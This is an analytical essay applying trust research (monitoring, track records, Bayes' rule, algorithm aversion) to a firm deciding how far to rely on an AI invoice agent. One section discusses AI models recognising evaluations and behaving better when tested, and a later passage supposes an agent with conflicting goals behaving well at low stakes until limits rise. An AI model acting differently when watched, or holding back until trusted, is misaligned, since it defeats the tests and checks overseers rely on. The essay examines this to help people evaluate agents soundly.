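A firm's new supplier starts at the first stage in the table. The firm knows little about him except that he wants the next order and wants to avoid a bad reference. By the second stage, after two years of late deliveries, price disputes and a flooded warehouse, the firm knows how he behaves under pressure. Very few suppliers reach the third stage, where the firm would let them negotiate on its behalf.

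The variety of dealings matters as much as their number. Lewicki and colleagues quote an earlier argument that a relationship matures only if the parties deal with each other often, over a long period and across a range of challenges. An agent that has paid 5,000 routine domestic bills has dealt with its user often but has faced a narrow range of challenges.

Many relationships stop at the first stage, and some should. Customers don't need to know their dry cleaner's values if their shirts come back clean at a fair price. Clients trust a stockbroker partly because securities law limits what the broker can do. Other relationships stop because the parties already know enough to see that they won't get closer, or because one has let the other down. A firm's relationship with its invoice agent is probably like a customer's with a dry cleaner, since the firm wants correct payments and doesn't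 need a bond.

Lewicki and Bunker also claim that getting to know an unreliable person can increase trust. If a friend who promises to come at seven always arrives at half past, the host learns to expect her then. This conflicts with the 1995 paper's point that predictability is not enough for trust, because the host can plan dinner around the friend's lateness but still can't trust her to be on time.

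The evidence for the stages is thin, as Lewicki and colleagues admit. An early study distinguished the three kinds of trust statistically but gave inconsistent results for the knowledge-based kind. Researchers have had the most trouble measuring calculus-based trust, the stage at which every relationship supposedly begins. In later studies, answers to the questions about it were not consistent with one another across different types of relationship, so the researchers dropped those questions. One of these later studies, however, followed people over time and found that trust developed.

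### Feeling valued

Depending on a partner becomes riskier as a relationship succeeds, because the more someone invests in it, the more a rejection hurts. In *Optimizing Assurance*, Murray, Holmes and Collins (2006) try to explain how people continue to depend on a partner despite this risk. Their risk-regulation model consists of three linked rules, which they illustrate with a couple, Sally and Harry. Sally wants to see an action film to take her mind off work, and Harry would prefer an art film.

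1. Because Sally's evening now depends on Harry, she looks for signs of whether he cares about her needs.
2. If he seems to care, she feels good about herself. If he doesn't, she feels hurt and her self-esteem drops.
3. She then adjusts how much she depends on him. If she feels valued she may tell him about her troubles at work, and if she feels rejected she keeps them to herself.

In this model, people increase or reduce their dependence a little at a time, based on how safe it has felt recently.

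*Dependence regulation in newlywed couples* (2012) tested the third rule over nine years of marriage. Changes in how much spouses felt their partner valued them predicted how dependent they were on the relationship, but changes in dependence did not predict how valued they felt. This counts against the rival explanation that people who are already stuck with a partner persuade themselves that the partner thinks highly of them. Changes in how valued spouses felt also predicted divorce, and their level of dependence helped to account for the link. The researchers considered and rejected other explanations, but they could not randomly assign spouses to feel valued, so something they did not measure, such as a spell of depression, could still have lowered both dependence and the feeling of being valued.

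Between people, dependence can reinforce itself. Wieselquist, Rusbult and colleagues (1999) combined research on commitment and trust. As Lewicki and colleagues summarise their findings, a person who depends on a relationship becomes committed to it and starts to make sacrifices for it. The partner notices the sacrifices, trusts the person more, and becomes more willing to depend in turn.

With an AI agent, half of this loop is missing. The director may come to depend on the agent, but her dependence does not make the agent more committed to her, though it might make its developer more committed if she is a large enough customer. She may still respond to signs of regard, much as the players described earlier gave fewer tokens to an AI they believed to be selfish. An agent that thanks her and asks about her week could make her feel valued, and so more willing to depend on it, even if it pays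 bills no more accurately than before.

### What predicts trust at work

In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity*, Colquitt, Scott and LePine (2007) tested the 1995 model by pooling results from 132 independent samples of adults, mostly from workplaces. They measured each relationship as a correlation (from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship) and corrected for unreliability in the questionnaires.

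| Perceived quality or trait | Correlation with trust | Weight with the others held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | .67 | .39 |
| Benevolence | .63 | .26 |
| Integrity | .62 | .15 |
| The trustor's propensity to trust | .27 | .12 |

On their own, the three qualities predict trust about equally well. The numbers in the second column are lower because the qualities overlap. People who think a manager is honest usually also think she is kind and competent. Each quality still improves the prediction when the other two are known, and ability improves it the most. Staff will probably place some trust in a manager who is good at her job but indifferent to them, though less than if she cared.

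These averages combine very different results. Chance and measurement error explained at most 12% of the variation between studies in how strongly each of the three qualities correlated with trust, so the setting must matter a good deal. Integrity, for instance, correlated more strongly with trust in leaders than with trust in coworkers. The trustor also reports both her opinion of the trustee and her level of trust, so a general liking for the trustee could inflate all the correlations.

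Across 13 samples and 1,384 people, trust correlated .42 with risk taking, which included delegating an important task, sharing information openly, or deciding not to monitor someone. Squaring that correlation shows that differences in trust account for roughly 18% of the differences in risk taking. That is a substantial link by the standards of workplace research, but risk taking could also depend heavily on the stakes, the alternatives and the boss's instructions.

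Colquitt and colleagues also found that ability and integrity predicted risk taking even among people with the same level of trust. Under the 1995 model, these qualities should affect risk taking only through trust. But a manager facing a deadline, for example, may give a task to the most skilled person available without feeling any more willing to be vulnerable to that person.

Mayer and colleagues guessed that different qualities matter at different times. The meta-analysis can't show whether they were right, because it doesn't follow relationships as they develop. Lewicki and colleagues complain that most research on trust has the same limitation.

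### Better odds from people than from chance

The threshold *L*/(*L* + *G*) leaves out betrayal aversion. Bohnet and Zeckhauser found that people tend to require better odds when the outcome depends on another person than when it depends on a lottery with the same payoffs. A low opinion of other people's honesty should not explain the gap, because participants stated the probability they needed rather than the probability they expected.

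One way to put betrayal aversion into the formula is to add a cost *b* for being betrayed, on top of the money lost. The threshold becomes

(*L* + *b*) / (*L* + *b* + *G*).

In the later study, participants required, on average, a 53.5% chance of success to depend on a person and a 49.4% chance to take a gamble. These figures allow a rough estimate of *b*. At the threshold, the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal the loss divided by the gain. The odds were 0.98 for the gamble and 1.15 for the person, about 18% higher. So the average participant behaved as if betrayal made a loss about 18% larger.

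For the invoice agent, an 18% surcharge would raise the cost of a wrong payment from $990 to about $1,168 and the threshold from 0.99 to 0.9915. The director would then tolerate between 8 and 9 errors in every 1,000 payments, down from 10. The surcharge applies only if she would feel betrayed by the agent's mistakes, rather than seeing them as she would a burst pipe.

These findings are only a rough guide, because the participants played for small sums against strangers and differed widely. The games were also one-off, so we can learn little from them about people who have already been betrayed and are deciding whether to carry on. Those people have new evidence about *p* and a fresh memory of how the betrayal felt.

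### Going beyond the evidence

The research so far treats trust mostly as a response to evidence. Some sociologists argue that this misses what is distinctive about trust. Colquitt and colleagues quote two of them, David Lewis and Andrew Weigert, who wrote that reason and experience merely "serve as the platform from which the leap is made".

In the best-known version of this idea, Niklas Luhmann argues that a person who tried to prepare for everything other people might do would never get anything done. Trust lets her act as though some of those possibilities will not happen, although she can't rule them out, so she always acts with more certainty than her information supports. But Lewicki and colleagues cite him for the view that things go best with healthy amounts of both trust and distrust.

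Guido Möllering called the leap "suspension". The trustor has good reasons to trust, but also doubts that those reasons don't answer. She sets the doubts aside and acts as if they were settled, though she can return to them later. *At What Level (and in Whom) We Trust* (Fulmer and Gelfand, 2012) treats this suspension of uncertainty as one way of describing the willingness to accept vulnerability. The component of trust that Rempel, Holmes and Zanna called faith is close to suspension.

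A sceptic could fairly say that a director who relies on her agent for routine bills is making a bet, not a leap. She has thousands of past cases to judge from. If she thinks the agent is right 99.5% of the time, and she needs 99%, she can rely on it and accept occasional losses. This description fits less well when a supplier goes bankrupt and its administrators send new bank details. If the agent has never met such a case, her records don't give her a percentage, and any figure she chose would be made up.

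The leap is hard to measure. Colquitt and colleagues suggest that a person's general propensity to trust shapes it. Propensity did predict trust beyond the three perceived qualities, but its weight was only .12. Either the leap is small in most working relationships or questionnaires about propensity mostly miss it. Luhmann and Möllering interpret trust, but neither gives a test that would distinguish these possibilities.

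Anthony Giddens wrote about lay people's dependence on things they cannot inspect. He used "expert systems" to mean the bodies of technical and professional knowledge behind modern life, not the AI programs of the same name. Someone who climbs the stairs at home relies on architects and builders whose calculations she could not check. She relies on the knowledge of their professions and usually knows nothing about them as individuals.

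Giddens thought this trust lasts because the systems mostly work, outside bodies regulate them, and people occasionally meet a representative at what he called an access point, such as a doctor's surgery or an aircraft cabin. Passengers who can't assess an engine can see that the crew look calm. By the 1995 paper's standard, much of this is confidence more than trust, because people rarely consider alternatives when they use something as ordinary as stairs.

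The invoice agent resembles Giddens's expert systems in that the director can't check the work behind it. A calm crew at the access point is weak evidence about the engine, but the crew will be on board if it fails. The invoice agent's polite, assured messages, by contrast, come from the system she is trying to assess, which has nothing to lose if the payment goes astray.

### What the director needs in order to carry on

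The threshold formula shows what has to be in place for continued dependence to make sense. The director needs an estimate of *p* that exceeds *L*/(*L* + *G*), which means she needs evidence about the agent. Predictability and knowledge-based trust both rest on such evidence. But her records only cover the kinds of bill the agent has already handled. If a share *q* of future bills will be of a new kind, then

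*p* = (1 − *q*) × *p*(familiar) + *q* × *p*(new).

Suppose the agent gets 99.8% of familiar bills right and 5% of next year's bills will be new to it. To reach 99% overall, it must get about 84% of the new ones right. If the firm expands abroad and 20% of the bills are new, it must get about 96% of them right. The agent's record with familiar bills, however long, does not directly show whether it can reach either figure.

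She therefore needs some reason to expect good conduct in new situations. With a clerk, the reason is usually his character. He has been honest about small things and kind when he had something to lose, so she expects him to ring her when the administrators' letter arrives. Rempel and his colleagues called this inference dependability, and she has to rely on faith for whatever it leaves uncertain. With an agent, the reason might be how its developer tested it, or rules that make it stop and ask. Without any such reason, she is relying on the record in cases it doesn't cover.

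Her losses also have to be tolerable, and they may not be even if the agent saves money on average. If the firm has $300,000 in the bank and the agent can send $400,000 in one transfer, a single error could ruin the firm before the savings from correct payments add up. With a spending limit of $5,000, the firm could survive the agent's mistakes and learn from them, even though the agent would be no more accurate. Lewicki and colleagues borrow the example of a farmer who sells vegetables from an unattended roadside stand. He trusts passers-by to pay, but he bolts down the cash box and puts out only a few vegetables at a time.

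## When does watching an agent build trust, and when does it weaken it?

Watching an agent gives the trustor evidence about it and a chance to step in before harm results. It also changes how the agent behaves if the agent knows someone is watching. If a farmer put up a camera at an unattended vegetable stand, he could see who paid and run out to stop a theft. Some passers-by would pay only because they had noticed the camera.

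Because of this change in behaviour, if everyone pays while the camera is running, the farmer gets his money but learns little about who would have paid without it. That only becomes a problem if he takes the payments as a sign that people are honest and removes the camera.

When an agent is being watched, its behavior is better evidence of its ability than of its integrity. A clerk who can't read a foreign invoice still can't read it with the director standing behind him, but a dishonest clerk can easily go an afternoon without stealing.

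### Good conduct with an obvious explanation

*How Monitoring Influences Trust* (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018) describes a 1958 experiment by Lloyd Strickland on whether supervisors allow for the effect of their own monitoring. Participants played a supervisor with two fictitious subordinates who had done similar work with similar results, but the supervisor had monitored one more than the other. Participants trusted the less monitored subordinate more.

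Presumably they reasoned that he had done well on his own, while the other might have done well because someone was watching. That reasoning is sound, but a supervisor who distrusts a clerk and checks everything he does never sees him do well without checks, so she never gets a reason to stop checking. Her distrust can last for years whether or not he deserves it.

Binding contracts can hinder trust for the same reason. In an experiment by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan (2002), which the Stanford Social Innovation Review describes, one player could keep $8 or hand it to a second player. Handing it over tripled it to $24. The second player then either split the money equally or kept $20 and left the first player with $4. Participants played four rounds.

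Some first players learned that the second player had chosen a binding contract, and they handed over the money every time. After two rounds, they learned that the second player had rejected the contract, and they then handed over the money only about 40% of the time. Among players who never had contracts, the rate started at about 86% and showed no such fall in the third round.

Handing over the $8 risks losing $4 to gain $4, so it pays on average if the chance of an equal split is above 50%. Two rounds of good conduct under contract evidently did not convince most first players that the chance was that high. Malhotra and Murnighan concluded that the contracts had kept players from seeing cooperation as a sign of trustworthiness.

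But another possible reason for the drop is that the first players had just found out that their partner no longer wanted to be bound, which is alarming in itself. The result would be easier to interpret if the experimenter had withdrawn the contract instead.

Malhotra and Murnighan suggest using non-binding agreements, such as verbal promises, to avoid this problem. These agreements set out what each party expects but leave both free to break their word, so when one party keeps its word, the other has some evidence of its good faith.

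### Trustees who know when someone is looking

Strickland's participants discounted good conduct under watch. Schweitzer and colleagues found people taking such conduct at face value.

In the first study, 80 fixed pairs of people played the trust game repeatedly. Each round, the trustor had five points, worth ten cents apiece, and any points she passed to the trustee quadrupled. Everyone played ten rounds, and after that each round had an 85% chance of leading to another, so nobody knew which would be the last. The trustor learned what the trustee had returned right after each watched round, but had to wait until the experiment was over to find out about the unwatched rounds.

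The researchers varied how often the trustor could watch and whether the trustee knew, before deciding, if the trustor would see the result. The trustor always knew which kind of round it was. In the table, a trustee cooperated if he returned more than the trustor had passed.

| Chance that a round was watched | Did the trustee know in advance? | Rounds in which trustors passed points | Rounds in which trustees cooperated |
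|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Yes | 83% | 61% |
| 80% | Yes | 97% | 75% |
| 40% | No | 94% | 71% |
| 80% | No | 80% | 83% |

Trustees who knew in advance whether the trustor would see the result cooperated in 88% of watched rounds and 35% of unwatched ones. Of the 42 whose behaviour the researchers could compare, 30 cooperated more often in watched rounds and three cooperated slightly more often in unwatched ones. The other nine behaved the same either way, and six of them always cooperated.

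The trustors barely adjusted in unwatched rounds, even though they knew that their partners knew nobody would see. They passed points in 94% of watched rounds and 83% of unwatched ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. In watched rounds, they made an average profit of over 80% on the points they passed. In unwatched rounds, they lost an average of 8% in one group and 24% in the other, though with so few pairs the true average could have been zero or even a gain.

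The trustors may have failed to put themselves in their partners' place, or they may have foreseen the poor returns but passed points anyway to avoid looking distrustful. To find out which, Schweitzer and colleagues ran a second study with 102 participants in Singapore and asked the trustors to predict what their partners would do.

The more cooperation trustors saw in watched rounds, the more they predicted in unwatched ones. Each cooperative round they saw raised the chance of an optimistic forecast by about 6 percentage points, and each uncooperative round lowered it by about 21. A cooperative round also raised the chance that they chose to trust by about 4 points, and an uncooperative one lowered it by about 17. One uncooperative round therefore offset roughly four cooperative ones. A wish to look trusting doesn't explain the optimistic forecasts, so at least some trustors were misjudging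 their partners.

Strickland's participants may have been more careful because of the study's design. They compared two subordinates who differed mainly in how much they had been monitored, so the monitoring was hard to overlook. The trustors in the later studies each had one partner and nobody to compare him with. A director with one clerk, or one invoice agent, is in the same position as those trustors.

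For the same amount of watching, trustees' cooperation rate was 8 to 10 percentage points higher if they didn't know when they would be watched. But trustors in these pairs passed points less often when they watched more (80% of rounds, compared with 94%), and it isn't clear why, since more watching went with better conduct by trustees.

### Diagnostic situations

A situation is diagnostic if a trustworthy agent and an untrustworthy one would act differently in it. Most working days are not diagnostic. For example, an honest clerk and a dishonest one both pay the electricity bill correctly, because neither would gain by doing otherwise.

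Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of conduct should change the director's mind. She starts with the odds that the agent is trustworthy and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that conduct from a trustworthy agent divided by its probability from an untrustworthy one. If both agents are equally likely to act that way, the ratio is 1 and her opinion should not change.

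Suppose she has hired a clerk and thinks it equally likely that he is trustworthy or an opportunist. A trustworthy clerk does the right thing 95% of the time, whether or not anyone is looking. For the opportunist, she can borrow the averages from the first study by Schweitzer and colleagues, 88% when he knows someone is watching and 35% when he knows nobody is. (Those averages include some honest people, so a real opportunist would probably behave worse unwatched.)

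| What the clerk does | If trustworthy | If an opportunist | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right thing, watched | 95% | 88% | 1.08 |
| Wrong thing, watched | 5% | 12% | 0.42 |
| Right thing, unwatched | 95% | 35% | 2.71 |
| Wrong thing, unwatched | 5% | 65% | 0.08 |

If the director watches him do the right thing five times, the odds that he is trustworthy rise from 1 to 1.08⁵, or about 1.5, which is a probability of 59%. Five good acts that he believed nobody would see raise the probability to over 99%. About 13 watched good acts provide as much evidence as one he believed nobody would see.

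So the trustors in the experiment were right to learn something from watched rounds, but they should have learned very little. The table also shows that the director learns more from misconduct under watch than from good conduct, because even an opportunist usually behaves while someone is looking.

The director can use evidence from unwatched conduct only if she eventually finds out about it. Suppose a supplier refunds $300 by mistake in March, and only the clerk opens the post, so he could keep the money without anyone seeing. An honest clerk reports the refund. If the clerk keeps it instead, the director finds out in December, when the supplier's annual statement arrives.

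Unannounced checks produce such evidence more regularly. If the clerk can't tell which bills the director will look at, he has no reason to treat those bills differently from the rest, so they are a fair sample of his work. But the checks only show how he works when he might be caught. A clerk who is honest when the director checks two bills in five may not stay honest if she stops checking.

### Controls that leave room for trust

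Control can also make an agent's conduct worse. In an experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006), a principal, the party who benefits from the work, either required a minimum effort from the agent or let the agent choose freely. On average, agents did less for principals who imposed the minimum. Falk and Kosfeld thought the agents did less because they felt mistrusted, and called this effect the hidden cost of control.

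The minimum restricted the agents' choices instead of monitoring them, so the experiment isn't directly about watching. Later experimenters reproduced the effect in a setting with informal agreements, but it disappeared when the minimum bound both parties. In other experiments that put both sides under the same restriction, adding an enforceable minimum to an informal agreement made things worse in only one of four games. People seem to resent a rule less if it also applies to whoever proposed it.

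This finding applies more to a firm's bookkeepers than to its software. A bookkeeper may stop making extra effort once her employer starts counting her keystrokes. There is no reason to assume an invoice agent would respond to a spending limit the same way.

Schoorman, Mayer and Davis revisited their model in 2007 and argued that control and trust can support each other, since both are ways of dealing with risk. If a manager doesn't trust an employee enough to accept the risk of a task, controls can reduce the risk to a level she will accept. But very strong controls hinder the growth of trust, because the employee has little chance to prove himself when there is real risk, and the manager attributes his good conduct to the controls.

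The invoice agent shows how the first part works. Without checks, a correct payment saves the firm $10 and a wrong one costs it $990, so the agent has to be right more than 99% of the time. Suppose a bookkeeper now checks each payment before it goes out, at a cost of $2, and stops 80% of the wrong ones. A correct payment then saves $8. If she stops a wrong one, the firm processes the bill by hand as it used to and loses only the $2. If she misses it, the firm loses $992. A wrong payment therefore costs $200 on average, and the threshold falls to 200/208, or about 96%.

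With the bookkeeper's checks, an agent that is right 98% of the time saves the firm almost $4 per bill instead of losing it $10. The checks have lowered the stakes enough that she can justify using the agent without raising her opinion of it.

If the director wants to learn whether she could safely drop the checks, she has to leave some bills unchecked. She might let bills under $40 go out unreviewed and check a random sample at the end of the month. Any losses would be small, and she would find out how the agent performs when nobody is there to stop its mistakes. She would also give up little by skipping these checks, since each one costs $2 and protects less than $40.

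### Tests that a model can recognise

An AI agent is in some ways easier to watch than a clerk, because the firm can log every payment and message without causing resentment. But much of the evidence about an AI model comes from tests done before the firm buys it, in which the developer puts the model in made-up situations and records what it does. For an invoice agent, the developer might invent a company, with suppliers and a ledger, and see whether the agent reports a bill it has paid twice.

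If the model can tell such a test from real work, the test resembles the rounds in which trustees knew that the trustor would see the result. Even a model that doesn't fear punishment could behave differently in the test, because its training may have produced one pattern of behaviour for material that looks like a test and another for everything else.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that signs of recognising a test rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run. The likelihood ratio gives a rough idea of how much such a change would weaken the evidence from tests.

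A hypothetical untrustworthy model behaves well 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 70% of the time when it doesn't. A trustworthy model behaves well 99% of the time whether or not it recognises a test. A tester starts with even odds that the model is trustworthy and sees good conduct in 20 tests.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Likelihood ratio per test | Probability that the model is trustworthy after 20 good results |
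|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.40 | 99.9% |
| 20.6% | 1.30 | 99.5% |
| 90% | 1.03 | 64% |

With these invented numbers, a rise to 20.6% makes the tests only a little less useful, because the model still fails to detect most of them. They become nearly worthless only when it detects almost all of them. The rise is therefore more worrying than the level reached in 2025.

The calculation is generous to the tester, however. It treats the 20 tests as independent, when they may all be variations on one idea. It also assumes that the model recognises every kind of test equally often. If it mostly recognises the ones that offer a strong temptation to misbehave, those are exactly the diagnostic ones, and the remaining tests reveal much less than their number suggests. And the reported percentages count only signs of recognition. A model could respond to the artificial features of a test without giving any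 sign of it, so the true share may be higher. (How far a model's written reasoning shows what drives its behaviour is a separate problem.)

A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave worse in real use. All 42 trustees in the comparison knew which rounds the trustor would see, and nine behaved the same in seen and unseen rounds. When a model recognises a test, its good conduct there is weaker evidence of good conduct elsewhere, but the recognition isn't evidence of bad conduct. A figure from an experimental training run also doesn't show how often a finished product recognises tests.

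The director can examine the agent's real work, which the developer's tests don't cover. If she checks a random sample of last month's payments against the suppliers' own records, there is no staged test for the agent to recognise. If the firm intends to log every payment permanently, she doesn't need to know how the agent would pay bills without a log.

She does need to know how the agent behaves in matters the log doesn't cover. If a supplier emails the agent to offer a 5% discount for early payment and the agent never tells her, the log will show correct payments at full price. To find out about the discount, she would have to go through the agent's mailbox or ask the supplier.

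## How much trust can a track record justify?

Suppose the director has compared a random sample of 300 of the agent's payments with the suppliers' own records and found all of them correct. How much this should reassure the director depends partly on arithmetic and partly on assumptions the director can't check with arithmetic.

### Three hundred clean payments

Let *s* be the number of successes in a record and *f* the number of failures. If the director began with no idea how good the agent was, and considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely (statisticians call this a uniform prior), the probability that the next payment will be correct is

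(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced this formula in the 18th century. An agent with success rate *p* gets *s* payments right in a row with probability *p*ˢ, so after a clean record of *s* payments the director should weight each possible *p* by *p*ˢ and take the average. That average is the integral of *p*ˢ⁺¹ from 0 to 1, which is 1/(*s* + 2), divided by the integral of *p*ˢ, which is 1/(*s* + 1). The result is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + 2), the fraction of successes she would get by adding one success and one failure to the record.

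For 300 clean payments the formula gives 301/302, or about 0.997, which is above the invoice agent's threshold of 0.99. The estimate reaches 0.99 after 98 clean payments. If one payment in the record was wrong, she needs 197 correct ones to reach 0.99, because each error raises the number required by 99.

An agent with an expected rate of 0.99 could still be worse than that. One that gets 2% of its payments wrong would produce 98 clean payments in a row about 14% of the time. A cautious director who wants to rule out such agents can use the rule of three. If *n* trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate *r*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

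With 300 clean payments the bound is 1%, meaning that an agent that fails 1% of the time or more would produce a record this clean at most about 5% of the time. So a director who wants to be confident that the agent meets the threshold needs at least about 300 clean payments, three times as many as she needs if she goes by the average.

Her starting assumption matters too. If similar software has been right about 95% of the time in her experience, she might start as though she had already seen 95 successes and 5 failures. The same 300 clean payments then raise her estimate to 395/400, or 0.9875, and she should keep the clerk a little longer.

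### Rare disasters

A track record is much less useful for ruling out errors that are rare and very expensive. If the agent saves $10 on each correct payment, a single $400,000 transfer to a fraudster would cancel the savings from 40,000 payments. To put the 95% upper bound on the rate of such transfers at one in 40,000, the director needs 120,000 payments without one, which would take 33 years if the firm pays 300 bills a month.

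After 5,000 payments without a disaster, the upper bound on the disaster rate is still 0.06%. At that rate, disasters would cost the firm an average of $240 per payment, compared with a saving of $10. Laplace's formula gives a lower expected cost, about $80, but most of that comes from the uniform prior, which treats a disaster rate of 50% as no less plausible than 0.01%, and nobody believes that about payment software. When disasters are rare, her conclusion depends mostly on what she assumed before she had any record.

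A hundred firms of this size could pool their records and have 120,000 payments in four months, but they would all have to use the same version of the agent on similar bills and report their disasters. A spending limit doesn't require other firms to cooperate. If the agent can lose at most $5,000 at a time, a disaster cancels the savings from 500 payments, and 1,500 clean payments are enough, which takes the firm five months.

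### What the formulas assume

Both formulas treat the payments like tosses of a single biased coin, with every result visible. This assumes that the agent stays the same, the tasks are similar, errors are independent, and failures come to light. The record can look the same even if any of these assumptions is false.

If the developer updated the agent after the first 200 payments, only the last 100 certainly describe the current version, and on those alone the upper bound is 3%. (How much of a record survives a new version is a question in its own right.)

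Similar tasks are hard to identify when the agent is an AI system. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes performance that is highly competent in some areas and highly error-prone in others, and users have trouble telling which are which. It cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made their work worse on others that looked similar. An agent may therefore handle one bill correctly and get another wrong, even if the two look alike to a bookkeeper.

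Errors are not independent if they have a common cause. Suppose the 300 bills came from 12 suppliers, 25 from each, and the agent either can or can't read a given supplier's layout. The director then has closer to 12 trials than 300. She can be fairly comfortable about the next bill from any of the 12. For a new supplier with a new layout, Laplace's formula gives 13/14, or about 93%, far below the threshold.

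Failures may also stay hidden. Suppliers complain when the agent pays them too little, but some keep quiet when it pays them twice. If the director relies on complaints and only half of the errors produce one, the upper bound on the error rate after 300 payments without a complaint is 2%, not 1%. If one error in five produces a complaint, the bound is 5%. Checking the suppliers' own records, as she did for her sample, avoids most of this problem but takes more work.

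### Good conduct at low stakes

A clerk who intends to steal one large sum has good reason to pay $40 bills honestly until someone lets him handle $50,000 ones. Suppose the director thinks there is a 5% chance that her clerk is like this. An honest clerk would pay the small bills correctly too, so after 300 of them, or 30,000, she has learned a lot about his skill, but the chance that he intends to steal is still 5%.

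An AI agent could have the same pattern in its record without planning anything. Fraudsters put more effort into forging a large bill than a small one, so the agent may face harder cases once the firm raises its limit. Large bills also tend to involve stages, deposits and disputed items. Training might have produced different behaviour for large sums, and an agent whose goals conflicted with the firm's could in principle hold back as the thief does. A record of small payments can't show how likely any of this is.

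The director can raise the limit in steps. Going from $500 to $50,000 takes seven steps if she at most doubles the limit each time, and at each step she can wait for a few hundred clean payments near the top of the range. This would catch a gradual decline early. A patient thief could still take the first sum he thinks is worth the trouble, so the steps would only limit the damage he does.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

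Research on how people use track records is older than current AI. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed decades of work on pilots, plant operators and others who depend on automatic systems. They call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, which can lead to misuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust, or trust that falls short of a system's capabilities, can lead people to reject a system that would have helped. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

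Besides calibration, Lee and See describe resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A director who rates their trust in the agent 6 out of 7 whether it is right 90% or 99.9% of the time has poor resolution. With the invoice agent, this would be expensive, because 98% and 99.5% both feel like "nearly always" but fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

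Trust can also be more or less specific, which a single overall rating does not show. With high functional specificity, the director trusts the agent with domestic bills but not with foreign ones. With high temporal specificity, her trust follows short-term changes, such as a bad week after a supplier redesigns its invoices.

Lee and See group the reasons for trusting automation into performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). These correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence. A track record is evidence about performance. Lee and See argue that trust with only one basis can be fragile, so a director who relies only on a clean record may lose confidence abruptly after the first failure.

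A general readiness to trust machines does not necessarily make people careless with them. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. Lee and See call the result unexpected and suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust, but they say this needs more research.

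### One failure against many successes

*Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) examines public distrust of the people who manage technological risks. Its asymmetry principle holds that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In Slovic's work on nuclear energy, bad news lowered people's stated trust much more than good news raised it. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) found the same asymmetry in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food.

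Laplace's formula is asymmetric too, so this need not be a bias. After 300 correct payments, another one raises the expected success rate by about 0.00001. An error lowers it by about 0.0033, or 301 times as much, and the agent then needs 301 more correct payments to return to its earlier rate. The better the record, the more a failure should count relative to another success. After 50 successes and 50 failures, another success or failure changes the rate by the same amount.

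People could still be overreacting, but to show that, a study would have to compare their reactions with what the evidence supports, not just find that bad news counts for more. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) complicates the principle further. Its two surveys, about the nuclear power industry and the food supply, found that people's existing trust mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad. All three works are about industries and the bodies that manage hazards, whose failures the public hears about mostly through the news, so they are at best indirect evidence about someone who sees an agent's results every day.

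### Algorithm aversion

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on what people do after seeing a machine make mistakes. In the first study, 361 participants acted as business school admissions officers and predicted real students' percentile ranks in their class. A statistical model also predicted these ranks from the same information.

Participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, made 15 of their own, did both, or did neither. They then chose whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or their own for 10 more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, and their own $1.38.

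Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This also held when they chose between the model and another person, and when they ranked US states by airline passengers, a task where human forecasts had nearly twice the model's error. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues also compared only those who had seen the model do better with people who had not seen it perform. In three of the four studies that allowed this comparison, those who had seen it do better still chose it significantly less often.

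Some loss of confidence was reasonable. Participants had heard that "thoughtful analysts" had built a sophisticated model, and then saw it miss by about 23 percentiles on average. The mistake was to switch to a worse forecaster. In the first study, confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

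*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) mentions two possible explanations: people expect too much of algorithms to begin with, and they doubt that an algorithm can learn from its mistakes. The second doubt is often correct. A clerk who sends $4,000 to the wrong account will probably check account numbers more carefully afterward, but a fixed statistical model will repeat its error until somebody changes it.

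Participants who hadn't seen the model's forecasts had more confidence in them than in the human forecasts, so the results also don't show that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, though they note that people have relied more on friends than on recommender systems in matters of taste, such as books, films and jokes.

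More recent work often uses the term "algorithm aversion" loosely. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) applies it to failures to follow correct algorithmic advice, which occurred in 45.1% of cases among members of the American public and 44.4% among participants from the US Military Academy at West Point. But people also ignore good advice from other people, and a refusal may only mean that someone trusted her own judgment.

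The model in these experiments came within 5 percentiles of the truth less than a fifth of the time, whereas users of the invoice agent may see no errors for months. Because the participants saw 15 imperfect forecasts in a row, it is harder to infer from their behavior whether the invoice agent's users would overreact to a first error.

### Repeated use, with and without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how people use an AI's track record when the AI can argue with them. Participants answered 30 hard two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability (a separate group got only 47% right). The participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" model always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" model always argued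 for the wrong one.

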